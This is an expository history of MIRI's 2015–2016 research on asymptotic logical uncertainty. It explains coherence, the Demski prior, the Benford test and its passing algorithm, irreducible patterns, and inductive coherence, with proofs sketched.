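# MIRI's asymptotic logical uncertainty program, 2015–2016: from the Benford test to logical induction

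## Uncertainty about logic, and the proposals made before 2015

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. For example, someone can understand every line of a program and still not know what it will print, because running it would take too long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence. In 2015 and 2016, a small group there looked for algorithms that assign probabilities to such facts and provably do it well in the long run. The search ended in 2016 with a criterion called logical induction.

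The usual example is whether the digit of π at position 10^100 is a 7. The definition of π determines the answer, and a short program could compute it, but nobody can run the program for long enough. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives a probability of roughly 10%, as most people would, because the digits examined so far are spread evenly and a reasoner can rely on that regularity without having proved it.

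That 10% is hard to fit into probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the digit is a 7. If B is true, a long enough calculation proves it from the axioms of arithmetic. Given those axioms, every statement then implies B, including 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 + 1 = 2 has probability 1, B must too. If B is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so B has probability 0.

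Standard probability theory handles uncertainty about logic badly because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that it treats a reasoner as already knowing every consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues complain in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016) that almost all formal theories of intelligence share this assumption. People don't satisfy it. The logician Haim Gaifman gives the example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. It isn't, though nobody proved that until long after his death. Combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, this mistake implied that 0 = 1, but he still did mathematics well.

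### Coherence

To say any of this exactly, fix a theory T, meaning a set of axioms in which one can state and prove claims about computations. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, will do, and so will the set theory ZFC. Let P be a function that gives each sentence in the language of T a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent, in the definition that Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, use, if it meets two conditions:

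- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem of T.
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The rule about implication follows. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) is the probability of the sentence "φ or not ψ" and cannot exceed 1. Since P(not ψ) = 1 − P(ψ), P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

A complete consistent extension of T is a set of sentences that contains T, contains no contradiction, and includes, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. There are many such extensions, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem PA leaves some sentences undecided, and one can settle those in different ways. Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of these extensions, in which the probability of φ is the total weight of the extensions that contain φ. Conversely, every such mixture is coherent. A theorem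 is in every extension, so it has probability 1, and two sentences that exclude each other are never in the same extension, so the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities.

A coherent P can therefore assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that T leaves undecided. The claim about the digit of π is either in every extension of PA or in none. The same is true of any claim about the output of a program that halts, because a step-by-step record of the run is a proof of what the program prints. Coherent distributions describe the beliefs a reasoner might reach after thinking forever. No program can compute such a distribution. Such a program would give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and a classical result shows that no program can separate the two.

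One way out, which Gaifman himself later proposed, is to define probabilities only on a finite set of sentences and require consistency only along chains of deduction that stay within the set. The work that MIRI built on instead defined probabilities on all sentences and aimed for a good coherent distribution that a program could at least approach.

### Three candidates

What would make one coherent distribution better than another? A natural wish is that it should learn from examples. After enough confirmed cases of "every x has property φ", the general claim ought to become nearly certain. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, worked out what that takes. Since the general claim implies each of its instances, its probability after n confirmed instances is

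P(∀x φ(x)) / P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)),

where t₁, t₂, … run through everything that has a name in the language. The ratio tends to 1 under two conditions. The denominator has to shrink to exactly P(∀x φ(x)), which is the Gaifman condition, and P(∀x φ(x)) has to be above zero, which their Cournot condition takes care of.

A probability distribution over models can violate the Gaifman condition because some models of simple axioms for arithmetic contain extra "nonstandard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. If all the weight is on a model in which φ holds for every ordinary number but fails for one nonstandard number, every instance anyone could check has probability 1 while the general claim has probability 0. Hutter and colleagues exclude this by allowing only "separating" models, in which any two functions that differ do so at some argument the language can name. To construct their distribution,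 they list all the sentences that have a separating model, pick one such model for the ith sentence, and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights sum to 1, every sentence on the list has positive probability, and the distribution confirms every universal claim that has a separating model.

The construction is elegant but cannot be computed, since the list alone requires knowing which sentences have separating models. Approximating it is no easier. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found that the problem is general, a result MIRI made public in December 2014 in *New report* (2014). A sentence is Π₁ if it has the form "for every x, R(x)", where a program can check R(x) for each x. It is Π₂ if it has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R(x, y) for each x and y. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" is Π₂ because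 it means that for every x there is a prime y larger than x. Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable procedure converges to probability 1 on true Π₁ sentences and obeys some plausible coherence properties, it ends up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences.

The argument is roughly as follows. If a Π₂ sentence is false, some particular x has no matching y. "No y matches this x" is then a true Π₁ sentence, so its probability goes to 1, and coherence drives the probability of the false Π₂ sentence to 0. If every true Π₂ sentence had a limit above some fixed level, say 0.01, one could tell the true Π₂ sentences from the false ones by watching whether their probabilities settle above or below 0.005. Computability theory rules that out, even for a procedure that may change its answer finitely many times before it settles. So true Π₂ sentences can have arbitrarily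 low limits.

Hutter and colleagues' distribution has this problem. Once the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, each instance of a true Π₂ sentence is a theorem, so the Gaifman condition requires the whole sentence to have probability 1. No algorithm converges to such a distribution, so getting one that a program can approach means giving up some of the learning from examples.

Demski had already made that trade. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski builds a theory at random, starting with a process that generates sentences by choosing each symbol from a grammar with a fixed probability. Jeremy Hahn, whose workshop notes call Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory, simplifies this to drawing each sentence with probability proportional to 2^(−length). The procedure then goes as follows.

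1. Start with the axioms of T, or with nothing.
2. Draw a random sentence.
3. If it contradicts the sentences kept so far, throw it away. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go back to step 2, forever.

The Demski prior of φ is the probability that φ is ever kept. A theorem never contradicts a consistent collection, and each new draw is another chance to pick it, so it is kept with probability 1. For any other sentence, either it or its negation is eventually kept, but never both. The sentences kept over the whole infinite run therefore form a random complete consistent extension of T, and by Gaifman's theorem the prior is coherent.

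Simple sentences also have a guaranteed minimum probability. If T doesn't refute φ and φ is the first sentence drawn, it stays. Its probability is therefore at least the chance of drawing it first, which is decent for short sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues give an explicit bound for a later variant, which draws random programs instead of random sentences and adds everything a program prints if it is all consistent with the collection. There the probability of φ is at least 2^(−|w|), where |w| is the length in bits of a program w that prints only φ. Even a very long sentence can have a relatively high lower bound if a short program prints it.

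The variant changes the intermediate approximations but not the final probabilities, according to the forum post *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original*. The original procedure might draw the sentence "this program prints at least one falsehood" about a program that prints only tautologies. That sentence can be consistent with everything kept so far, and once it is accepted, the procedure must reject "everything this program prints is true". The variant draws programs instead of sentences, so an earlier draw can block a program only by contradicting particular sentences that it prints.

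Step 3 is the only step a computer cannot carry out, because no program can always tell whether a collection of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation replaces this check with a time-limited search for contradictions. To estimate the probability of A, the algorithm draws sentences one at a time, searches for a contradiction for time t after each draw, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. When A or its negation comes up, the algorithm records which one, raises t by one and starts again from an empty collection. The estimate is the fraction of runs that ended in A. (The counts for A and its negation both start at 1, so the first estimate is one half.) Any given contradiction can be found in finite time, so the share of runs with an undetected contradiction approaches zero as t grows, and the estimate converges to the Demski prior.

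While t is too small for the algorithm to work out the digit of π, it can't rule out either "the digit is a 7" or its negation. Its estimate then depends on which of the two the grammar tends to write first and on what else the run has already accepted. The convergence proof gives no reason to expect an estimate near 10%. Demski did think the approximations had good properties here, because they treat a statement whose proof is too long to find like an unprovable one. Its probability should therefore depend on how well it fits the evidence, and a general claim should tend to become more probable as its instances are confirmed. He added that he couldn't make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation. He also acknowledged that, unlike the prior of Hutter and colleagues, his does not give a general claim a probability that approaches 1 as confirmed instances accumulate.

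Paul Christiano, then a student at UC Berkeley and a MIRI research associate, approached the problem by considering reasoners with limited resources. His report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, announced in MIRI's *New report* (June 2014), proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updates them on observations. Christiano saw the difficulty as deciding how far to relax logical consistency. The constraints must be loose enough for a bounded reasoner to meet, but tight enough for it to draw useful inferences and update correctly on evidence. He also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that observations of the world can affect beliefs about mathematics.

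### MIRI's questions

In January 2015 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI reviewed this work in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, the third of six papers setting out the institute's research agenda. They begin with the example of a black box containing a very complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at one end and drops out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty about the world, which probability theory handles well. Someone who has the blueprints but can't work through them is logically uncertain, and has to treat both chutes as possible even though the blueprints rule one out.

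This is odd, because one of the two outcomes is a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask what exactly these impossible possibilities are, and what prior distribution over them is reasonable. In their broader agenda paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they suggest that for a limited reasoner an impossible possibility can be any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, which the reasoner drops as soon as it finds a contradiction. No algorithm can compute the prior proposed by Hutter and colleagues, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote of Demski's and Christiano's priors that "neither seems fully satisfactory." Part of the difficulty, they thought, was that it wasn't clear which properties one should want from a prior, or which ones are possible at all.

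MIRI, an institute worried about dangerous AI, studied logical uncertainty because any system that writes software or weighs complicated plans must reason about things whose rules it has but whose results it hasn't worked out. The case that concerned MIRI most was a system that improves itself. Such a system has its proposed successor's code and must judge what that code will do, but can't run it through every situation. That judgment matters a great deal if the successor is far more capable. Soares and Fallenstein argue that one can't ask whether a practical system reasons well in these cases until there is a theory of what reasoning well would mean. They compare this to chess, where it would be hard to justify trusting a rule of thumb before anyone had the idea of searching a tree of moves.

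One can doubt that theory has to come before practice. The agenda paper grants that application has often come first, and insists on starting with theory only for safety-critical applications, where mistakes can put lives at risk. Its authors were also unsure whether probabilities on logical sentences capture the kind of reasoning a realistic agent would do. They started with such probabilities because the language of arithmetic includes a sentence that is true exactly when the ball drops into a given chute.

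### What a limit leaves open

When the 2015 report went up on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to its wish-list for priors. The reader argued that a reasoner's probabilities change as it computes, so the whole algorithm should be judged rather than the ideal distribution it approaches. This objection identifies the main weakness of everything described so far. The reply in the thread agreed about the algorithm but defended the wish-list as a quick test of whether an idea was worth pursuing.

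Garrabrant and colleagues define an approximation scheme as a program M that takes a number n and a sentence φ and returns a probability Mₙ(φ). The number n is the stage, and later stages allow more computing time. The scheme is coherent in the limit if Mₙ(φ) converges for every φ and the limits form a coherent distribution. Demski's algorithm meets this condition, but the condition does not constrain the probabilities at any particular stage. For each sentence, a scheme could return nonsense for any finite number of stages without changing the limits. For example, it could give 99% to each of the ten possible values of our digit of π until it had computed the digit.

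One attempted repair, from Demski's paper, requires stage n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. This doesn't help, because the scheme can still assign any probability to a sentence until it finds the proof, and the goal was to have a sensible probability before then.

The probabilities Mₙ(φ) can be arranged in a table with a row for each sentence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and a column for each stage of computation n. Let φₙ be "the digit of π at position 10^(10^n) is a 7", and suppose that stage n never has enough time to compute that digit. Coherence in the limit is a condition on the rows. It concerns lim Mₙ(φ), the limit for a fixed sentence as computing time grows, and for each of these sentences the correct limit is 0 or 1. Along the diagonal, the limit is lim Mₙ(φₙ), and the sentences get harder at least as fast as the computing time grows. The sensible value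 for this limit is 10%, because the digit is always out of reach at stage n. The work before 2015 had constrained only the limits along the rows.

MIRI's researchers wanted the diagonal to meet two requirements. First, if a program prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever on each input, the probabilities of "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" should come to add up to at most 1 well before it is feasible to run the program. This requirement grew into inductive coherence. Second, where sentences are true with a steady frequency and show no other usable pattern, as seems to be the case for sentences about the digits of π, the probabilities should settle on that frequency. The Benford test is the simplest version of the second requirement.

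## The Benford test and the algorithm that passes it

Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of them begin with a 1, 18% with a 2 and 5% with a 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. The number 3^k begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k·log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log₁₀ 3 is irrational.

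The Benford test concerns the first digits of powers of 3 that are far too large to compute. In up-arrow notation, one arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. Two arrows give 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The number with n arrows is written 3↑ⁿ3. Its first digit is 2 for n = 1 and 7 for n = 2. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit for n = 3. Someone who has to give a quick probability that 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1 can only note that it is a power of 3 and answer 30.1%.

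Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of all sentences in the language of ZFC, and let sₙ be the position of "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" in that list. A program M takes a number N and returns a probability M(N) for the sentence φ_N within a time limit that depends on N. It passes the Benford test if M(sₙ) converges to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. Since N fixes both the sentence and the time allowed, the test constrains the probabilities M gives to successive sentences, each within its own time limit, and not the probabilities it would give to a single sentence with more and more time. The time limit depends on a function T(N), which may grow as fast as 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. 3↑ⁿ3 eventually outgrows even this bound because n increases while k is fixed.

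Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at UCLA and MIRI, first posed the test in 2015 in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts. That version used the Ackermann numbers n↑ⁿn. When n is a power of 10, n↑ⁿn is too, so it begins with a 1. The definition therefore required a probability of 1 in those cases and 0.301 in the others. One reader doubted that the test was fair at every level of computing power, since n↑ⁿn is even whenever n is. Garrabrant replied that the test concerns the first digit, which parity hardly affects, and that only the powers of 10 are special. A later post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* switched to 3↑ⁿ3, for which 0.301 is always the reasonable answer.

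### Irreducible patterns

A program that answers 0.301 to every question passes the test. To rule this out, the test has to cover patterns that the programmer didn't know about in advance. It also needs a criterion for when a frequency is the best available answer. If a fast program could pick out values of n for which 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1 half the time, a good reasoner would assign 50% to those cases.

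Let S be an infinite set of positions in the list. Suppose that ZFC proves or disproves every sentence φ_N with N in S, and that some program can recognise the members of S within time T(N). S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3,

|r(m, W) − p| < c·K(W)·√(log log m) / √m.

Here W selects the members of S that it accepts within time T(N). K(W) is the length of W in bits, and r(m, W) is the proportion of provable sentences among the first m that W selects. The condition doesn't apply if W selects fewer than m. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as m grows, so if W selects infinitely many sentences within the time limit, the proportion of provable ones must approach p.

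The bound takes its form from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the number of heads in a run of coin flips deviates from its expected value. If a coin lands heads with probability p, then as m grows, the number of heads in m flips repeatedly differs from mp by roughly a constant times √(m log log m), but in the long run never by much more. Dividing by m gives the deviation in the frequency of heads, √(log log m)/√m up to the same constant. If the bound shrank any faster, real coin flips would fail the test.

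The bound includes the factor K(W) because some programs will select an unrepresentative run of heads by chance, and the number of programs that could do so grows with program length. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this allowance is large enough. For a suitable c, a program of at least 2^ℓ bits breaks the bound with probability at most ε^(2^ℓ), and at most 4^(2^ℓ) programs have between 2^ℓ and 2^(ℓ+1) bits. The probability that any program breaks the bound is therefore at most the sum of (4ε)^(2^ℓ) over all ℓ, which can be made arbitrarily small by increasing c. So if independent coin flips decided which sentences in S were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

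The generalized Benford test requires that, for every irreducible pattern with probability p, M(N) converges to p along the pattern. Always answering 0.301 now fails, because "1 + 1 = 2" with 0, 2, 4, … negation signs in front is an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

Nobody had proved the conjecture that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern, or even that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law. An algorithm that passes the generalized test therefore passes the original one only if the conjecture holds. In the conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues call the conjecture likely but not too important, because any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys Benford's law could serve as the example instead.

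### The attempt modelled on Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of bits. It uses all programs that reproduce the bits seen so far, giving shorter ones more weight. Applied directly to logic, it would settle on a program that searches for proofs, which gives the right answers but much too late. Garrabrant's first attempt, which he described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* as a surprising failure, added time limits. To predict answer number N, the algorithm computes the first n correct answers, where n is much smaller than N. It then draws random programs, short ones most often, until it finds one that quickly gets all n answers right, and copies that program's answer to question N. The programs can flip coins, so the output is random, and the chance of getting "true" serves as the probability.

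There was good reason to expect this to work. Suppose a program does well on everything except the Benford sentences, where it says "true" too often. Patching it to say "true" there 30.1% of the time makes it longer, so the algorithm draws the patched program less often. But each further Benford sentence raises the patched program's chance of a perfect record relative to the original's, and eventually this outweighs the extra length. Garrabrant believed that the argument holds when the algorithm faces only Benford sentences, though he had not written up the proof.

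It goes wrong when other questions are mixed in. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, gives an example with a function f whose value f(n) takes 2ⁿ steps to compute. To any faster program, the values look like flips of a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. The sequence E to be predicted is:

- E(2k) = f(2k)
- E(2k + 1) = f(2k + 1) XOR f(10^k), where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1.

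The predictor gets about N² steps for bit number N, which is too few to compute f(N). It should therefore assign probability 1/3 to a 1 at even positions and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 at odd positions.

Position 10^k comes long after position 2k + 1, so by then a program has time to compute f(2k + 1). If f(2k + 1) is 0, E(2k + 1) and E(10^k) are the same bit. A program can then repeat at position 10^k whatever it guessed at position 2k + 1 and be right both times or wrong both times. A program that flips a new coin has to guess correctly twice. Since the algorithm keeps only programs with a perfect record, the ones that repeat their guesses come to predominate, and the prediction for E(10^k) becomes 4/9. If f(2k + 1) is 1, the successful programs reverse their earlier guess, which gives 5/9. The prediction switches between these two values and never approaches 1/3, even though the earlier guess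 was made without knowing the bit and is no evidence about E(10^k).

*Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)* proposes a repair. It tests programs only on questions far enough apart to compute every earlier answer before guessing the next. It chooses the questions partly at random, so that programs can't predict when they won't be checked. But a note in the draft marks one step of the proof as wrong.

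The example uses an artificial sequence, and Garrabrant admitted in the comments on his post that he had no proof that the failure extends to the full list of ZFC sentences. But he pointed out that nothing in the algorithm depends on which sequence it predicts, so there is no reason to expect it to do better on ZFC. He also suspected that any method must fail if it scores whole programs by their correct answers and then samples them by score and simplicity.

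### Searching for a reference class

The algorithm that succeeded, first posted as BenfordLearner in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, estimates a sentence's probability from how often similar sentences are true, much as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. It doesn't look for one program that answers everything. The hard part is choosing which sentences count as similar. The algorithm looks for a class of sentences that is simple to describe and in which no subset that can be picked out quickly has a clearly different frequency of truths.

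To judge the sentence φ_N, it uses these quantities:

- P is a candidate probability, one of 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1.
- X is a program that defines a reference class, and Y is a program that defines a sub-selection. Both have fewer than log N bits, and both must accept N within T(N) steps, so φ_N belongs to the class and to the sub-selection.
- K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of X and Y in bits.
- Q is the number of past cases available. The algorithm goes in order through the numbers i ≤ N that X and Y both accept within time T(i), and spends up to T(N) steps looking for a proof or disproof of each φᵢ. It stops at the first sentence it can't settle, and Q is the number it settled before that.
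- F is the proportion of those Q sentences that it proved.

The penalty for a given P, X and Y is

B = max( K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) ).

For each P, the algorithm finds the lowest penalty B that any X achieves against each Y, then takes the maximum of these values over all Y. It returns the P for which this maximum is smallest, which is the P that achieves min_P max_Y min_X B.

The second term in B is the bound from the definition of irreducible patterns, rearranged to measure how far the observed frequency F is from P, relative to the deviation expected from a coin. The order of the maximum and minimum is easiest to follow as an argument between a critic and a defender of P. The critic picks a sub-selection Y in which the frequency looks wrong. The defender answers with a class X, and the algorithm counts only cases in both. The defender can weaken the critic's evidence by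 choosing a very narrow class with few settled cases, but such a class usually takes more bits to describe, which raises K(X).

Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents a bias, though it means ignoring later sentences that might be easy to settle. If true sentences in some class tend to have short proofs and false ones long disproofs, the sentences settled so far will be mostly true, whatever the real frequency of true sentences in the class.

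Suppose K(X) = 20, K(Y) = 10 and F = 0.301, and take natural logarithms. After a million cases, the second term for P = 0.35 is only about 3, so the penalty is still K(X) = 20, the same as for P = 0.301. The cases start to count against P = 0.35 only when the second term reaches 20. This happens when Q/(log log Q) equals (20 × 10/0.049)², or about 16.7 million, which corresponds to about Q = 48 million. For the cruder guess P = 0.5, it happens at about Q = 2.7 million. These programs are extremely short, and doubling both lengths would require roughly sixteen times as many cases.

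The Benford sentences could never supply that many cases in practice, because simple arithmetic settles the first two and the third is already infeasible to settle. The algorithm passes only in the limit. Every sentence in an irreducible pattern has a proof or disproof of some finite length, and T(N) grows without bound, so Q eventually exceeds any given number.

The running time is O(T(N)·N⁴·log T(N)). The algorithm tries about N values of P, fewer than N programs each for X and Y, and up to N past cases, which makes about N⁴ combinations. Simulating a program for T(N) steps takes on the order of T(N)·log T(N) steps. Even with the smallest allowed limit, T(N) = N, the bound for the millionth sentence is more than 10^30 steps. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted only to show that the running time isn't far above T(N), the time they allow the programs that look for patterns.

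### Why it converges to p

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises it. The proof has two lemmas, one giving the argument from the defender's side and the other giving the same argument from the critic's.

The first lemma shows that, for the candidate P closest below p, the algorithm computes a value less than some number C that doesn't depend on N. If the defender always answers with X = Z, then any Y makes a quick sub-selection from S, and the frequency there is close to p by the definition of an irreducible pattern. The second term of the penalty therefore stays below a constant, and so does K(Z).

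The second lemma says that every P that differs from p by at least ε has a value of at least C once N is large enough. The critic picks Y = Z. If the defender answers with a class of C bits or more, the penalty is already at least C. Only finitely many shorter programs remain. Those that accept only finitely many members of S drop out once N is large, because X has to accept N. Each of the others selects infinitely many members of S, so F approaches p while Q keeps growing. The second term is then at least ε·√Q/(K(Z)·√(log log Q)) − c, where c is the constant for S. This bound grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds C.

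The algorithm returns the P with the smallest value. Some P has a value below C, and every P that differs from p by ε or more has a value of at least C, so for large N in S the output is within ε of p. Since ε was arbitrary, the algorithm passes the generalized Benford test.

Other algorithms can also pass the generalized Benford test. In *The Bayes Score Meliorizer*, randomly drawn programs take turns challenging a champion. The nth challenger replaces the champion if the combined probability it gave to the correct answers is at least n times the champion's, counting only questions that both answered. A proof sketch covers patterns with a rational p. Although the method can pass the test, the idea went no further because the method didn't seem to predict as well as every program it samples when no single program describes the truth well.

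Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the forum, reached a similar result from complexity theory. Kosoy (2015), in *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*, studies a function f on randomly drawn inputs. An optimal predictor scheme is, roughly, an efficient predictor whose average squared error no other efficient predictor can noticeably improve on. Kosoy defines f as irreducible with expectation α if f − α has almost no correlation with any efficient yes-or-no selection of inputs. She proves that this holds exactly when always answering α is optimal, and that every optimal predictor is then close to α. She also proves that Garrabrant's definition implies hers if it is modified slightly to allow randomized selection programs and a family of time limits. Kosoy's predictors are close to α on average over the inputs, while Garrabrant's algorithm has to converge along every irreducible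 pattern in a fixed list.

### Undecidable sentences

Sentences that ZFC leaves undecided cause no problem if they lie outside the pattern. According to *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, the researchers first aimed only at questions that always have an answer, but the algorithm they found extended easily to lists that include questions without one. If the pattern itself contains an undecidable sentence, however, the count stops there permanently and the algorithm learns nothing from later cases.

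Garrabrant therefore proposed a harder test in *Benford test with gaps*. Suppose the sentences in a pattern look like results of a three-way draw, true with probability p, false with probability q and otherwise undecidable. An algorithm passes if the probabilities it assigns to these sentences approach the interval from p to 1 − q. Garrabrant showed that no algorithm can always meet the stronger requirement that these probabilities converge to p/(p + q), the frequency of true sentences among the decidable ones.

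The proof starts with sentences that are true, false or undecidable a third of the time each, so that M would have to converge to 1/2. It then changes the undecidable ones so that the nth becomes true if M gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times. If M does that only finitely often, only finitely many sentences change, and M must still converge to 1/2. But then it gives probabilities below 3/5 infinitely often, a contradiction. If M goes below 3/5 infinitely often, every undecidable sentence becomes true. Two thirds of the sentences are then true and one third false, so M must converge to 2/3, which it can't do if it keeps falling below 3/5. The interval version avoids this contradiction because a steady answer of 2/3 is acceptable in both cases.

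Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that passed the test with gaps. He cared about this version of the test because every method he had for the ordinary Benford test stopped counting at the first sentence that looked undecidable, which seemed to hinder coherence.

Garrabrant and colleagues named the lack of coherence as the main drawback of their work. Unlike approximations to the Demski prior, their algorithm was not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit. It gives each sentence only one probability, so they define convergence on a sentence ψ using the sequence ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ and so on, whose members are logically equivalent but get increasing amounts of computing time. If ψ is provable, this sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the algorithm's probabilities converge to 1. If ψ is disprovable, they converge to 0. If ψ is undecidable, it wasn't clear whether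 they converge.

The preprint ends with two open questions, which logical induction settled in 2016. Question 6.3 is whether some program passes the generalized Benford test and also converges to some value P(ψ) for every sentence ψ. Question 6.5 is whether a program can do this with a coherent P.

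## Inductive coherence, and learning when answers arrive late

Both open questions concern a single algorithm that learns frequencies and also respects logic. MIRI's researchers addressed these aims separately in two papers posted on 18 April 2016. One deals with logical relations between claims, and the other with learning frequencies when the answers take longer and longer to arrive.

### Logical relations before the proofs

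*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, was originally titled *Uniform Coherence*, so older posts use "uniform coherence" for the same property. Inductive coherence constrains the diagonal of the table, where the sentence changes along with the stage.

A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is quickly computable if some program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The program doesn't have to find out whether the sentence is true. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. An approximation scheme M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

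1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and T proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever all three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for each n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

Condition 3 covers a program that prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever on each input. The program can't print both 0 and 1 on input n, so the probabilities of "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" must come to total at most 1, even if stage n is far too early to run the program.

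It also covers theorems. If every φₙ is a theorem, then exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so Mₙ(φₙ) + 2Mₙ(⊥) tends to 1. Since Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.

This argument doesn't depend on the length of the proofs, so Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1 even if the length of the shortest proof of φₙ grows superexponentially with n. Similarly, if T proves that φₙ and ψₙ are equivalent for each n, the difference between their probabilities must tend to 0. These guarantees concern the stage by which M's probabilities reflect a pattern, but they don't limit how long M takes to compute the probabilities at that stage.

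Limit coherence follows from applying the conditions to constant sequences. A program that ignores n and always writes the same sentence φ produces a quickly computable sequence, and φ implies itself, so Mₙ(φ) converges to some P(φ) by condition 2. Theorems get P(φ) = 1 by the argument above. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then exactly one of φ, ψ and "neither" is true, and exactly one of "φ or ψ", "neither" and ⊥ is true. By condition 3, the probabilities in each set sum to 1 in the limit, and subtracting one sum from the other gives P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

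Condition 2 covers sequences of different sentences as well as constant ones. An anonymous reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the foundation commissioned while deciding on a grant to MIRI, saw no reason to care about sequences of different sentences, but they are useful for infinite lists of mutually exclusive claims. Let φₙ be "this program halts and prints n", and let ψₙ be "it halts and prints a number from 1 to n". Each ψₙ implies the next, so Mₙ(ψₙ) converges to some p, and the probability of "not ψₙ" converges to 1 − p. Mₙ(ψₙ₋₁) also converges to p, because condition 2 applies to a sequence that alternates between ψₙ and ψₙ₋₁. Exactly one of ψₙ₋₁, φₙ and "not ψₙ" is true, so their probabilities sum to 1 in the limit, and the probability of φₙ converges to 0.

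### The modified Demski prior

The algorithm that meets the three conditions approximates the variant of the Demski prior that draws programs instead of sentences. Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant developed the variant, and *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits the proof of inductive coherence mainly to Fallenstein. At stage n the algorithm works as follows.

1. Start a collection with the first n axioms of T.
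2. Draw 2ⁿ random programs, each a string of 2ⁿ coin flips. Run each for 2ⁿ steps and read its output as a list of sentences.
3. Go through the lists in order. Add a whole list if the enlarged collection passes a bounded consistency check, and otherwise discard it.

Mₙ(φ) is the probability that φ ends up in the collection.

The check rejects a collection if a proof of length 2ⁿ or less derives a contradiction from it. It also rejects a collection if, for some sentence φ of length up to 2ⁿ, part of the collection would fail the check whether φ or "not φ" were added to it. Without this rule, the algorithm could accept a collection and then have to reject both φ and its negation, so their probabilities would not add up to 1.

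The algorithm can accept theorems before it could prove them. Suppose a program w prints a quickly computable sequence of theorems. As n grows, the chance that at least one of the 2ⁿ draws begins with w tends to 1. Since w prints only theorems, it can conflict only with earlier lists that contradict T. Each of those contradictions has a proof of some fixed length, so at a late enough stage the algorithm has discarded those lists by the time it reaches w. It then accepts everything w has printed so far, including φₙ, without looking for a proof of φₙ.

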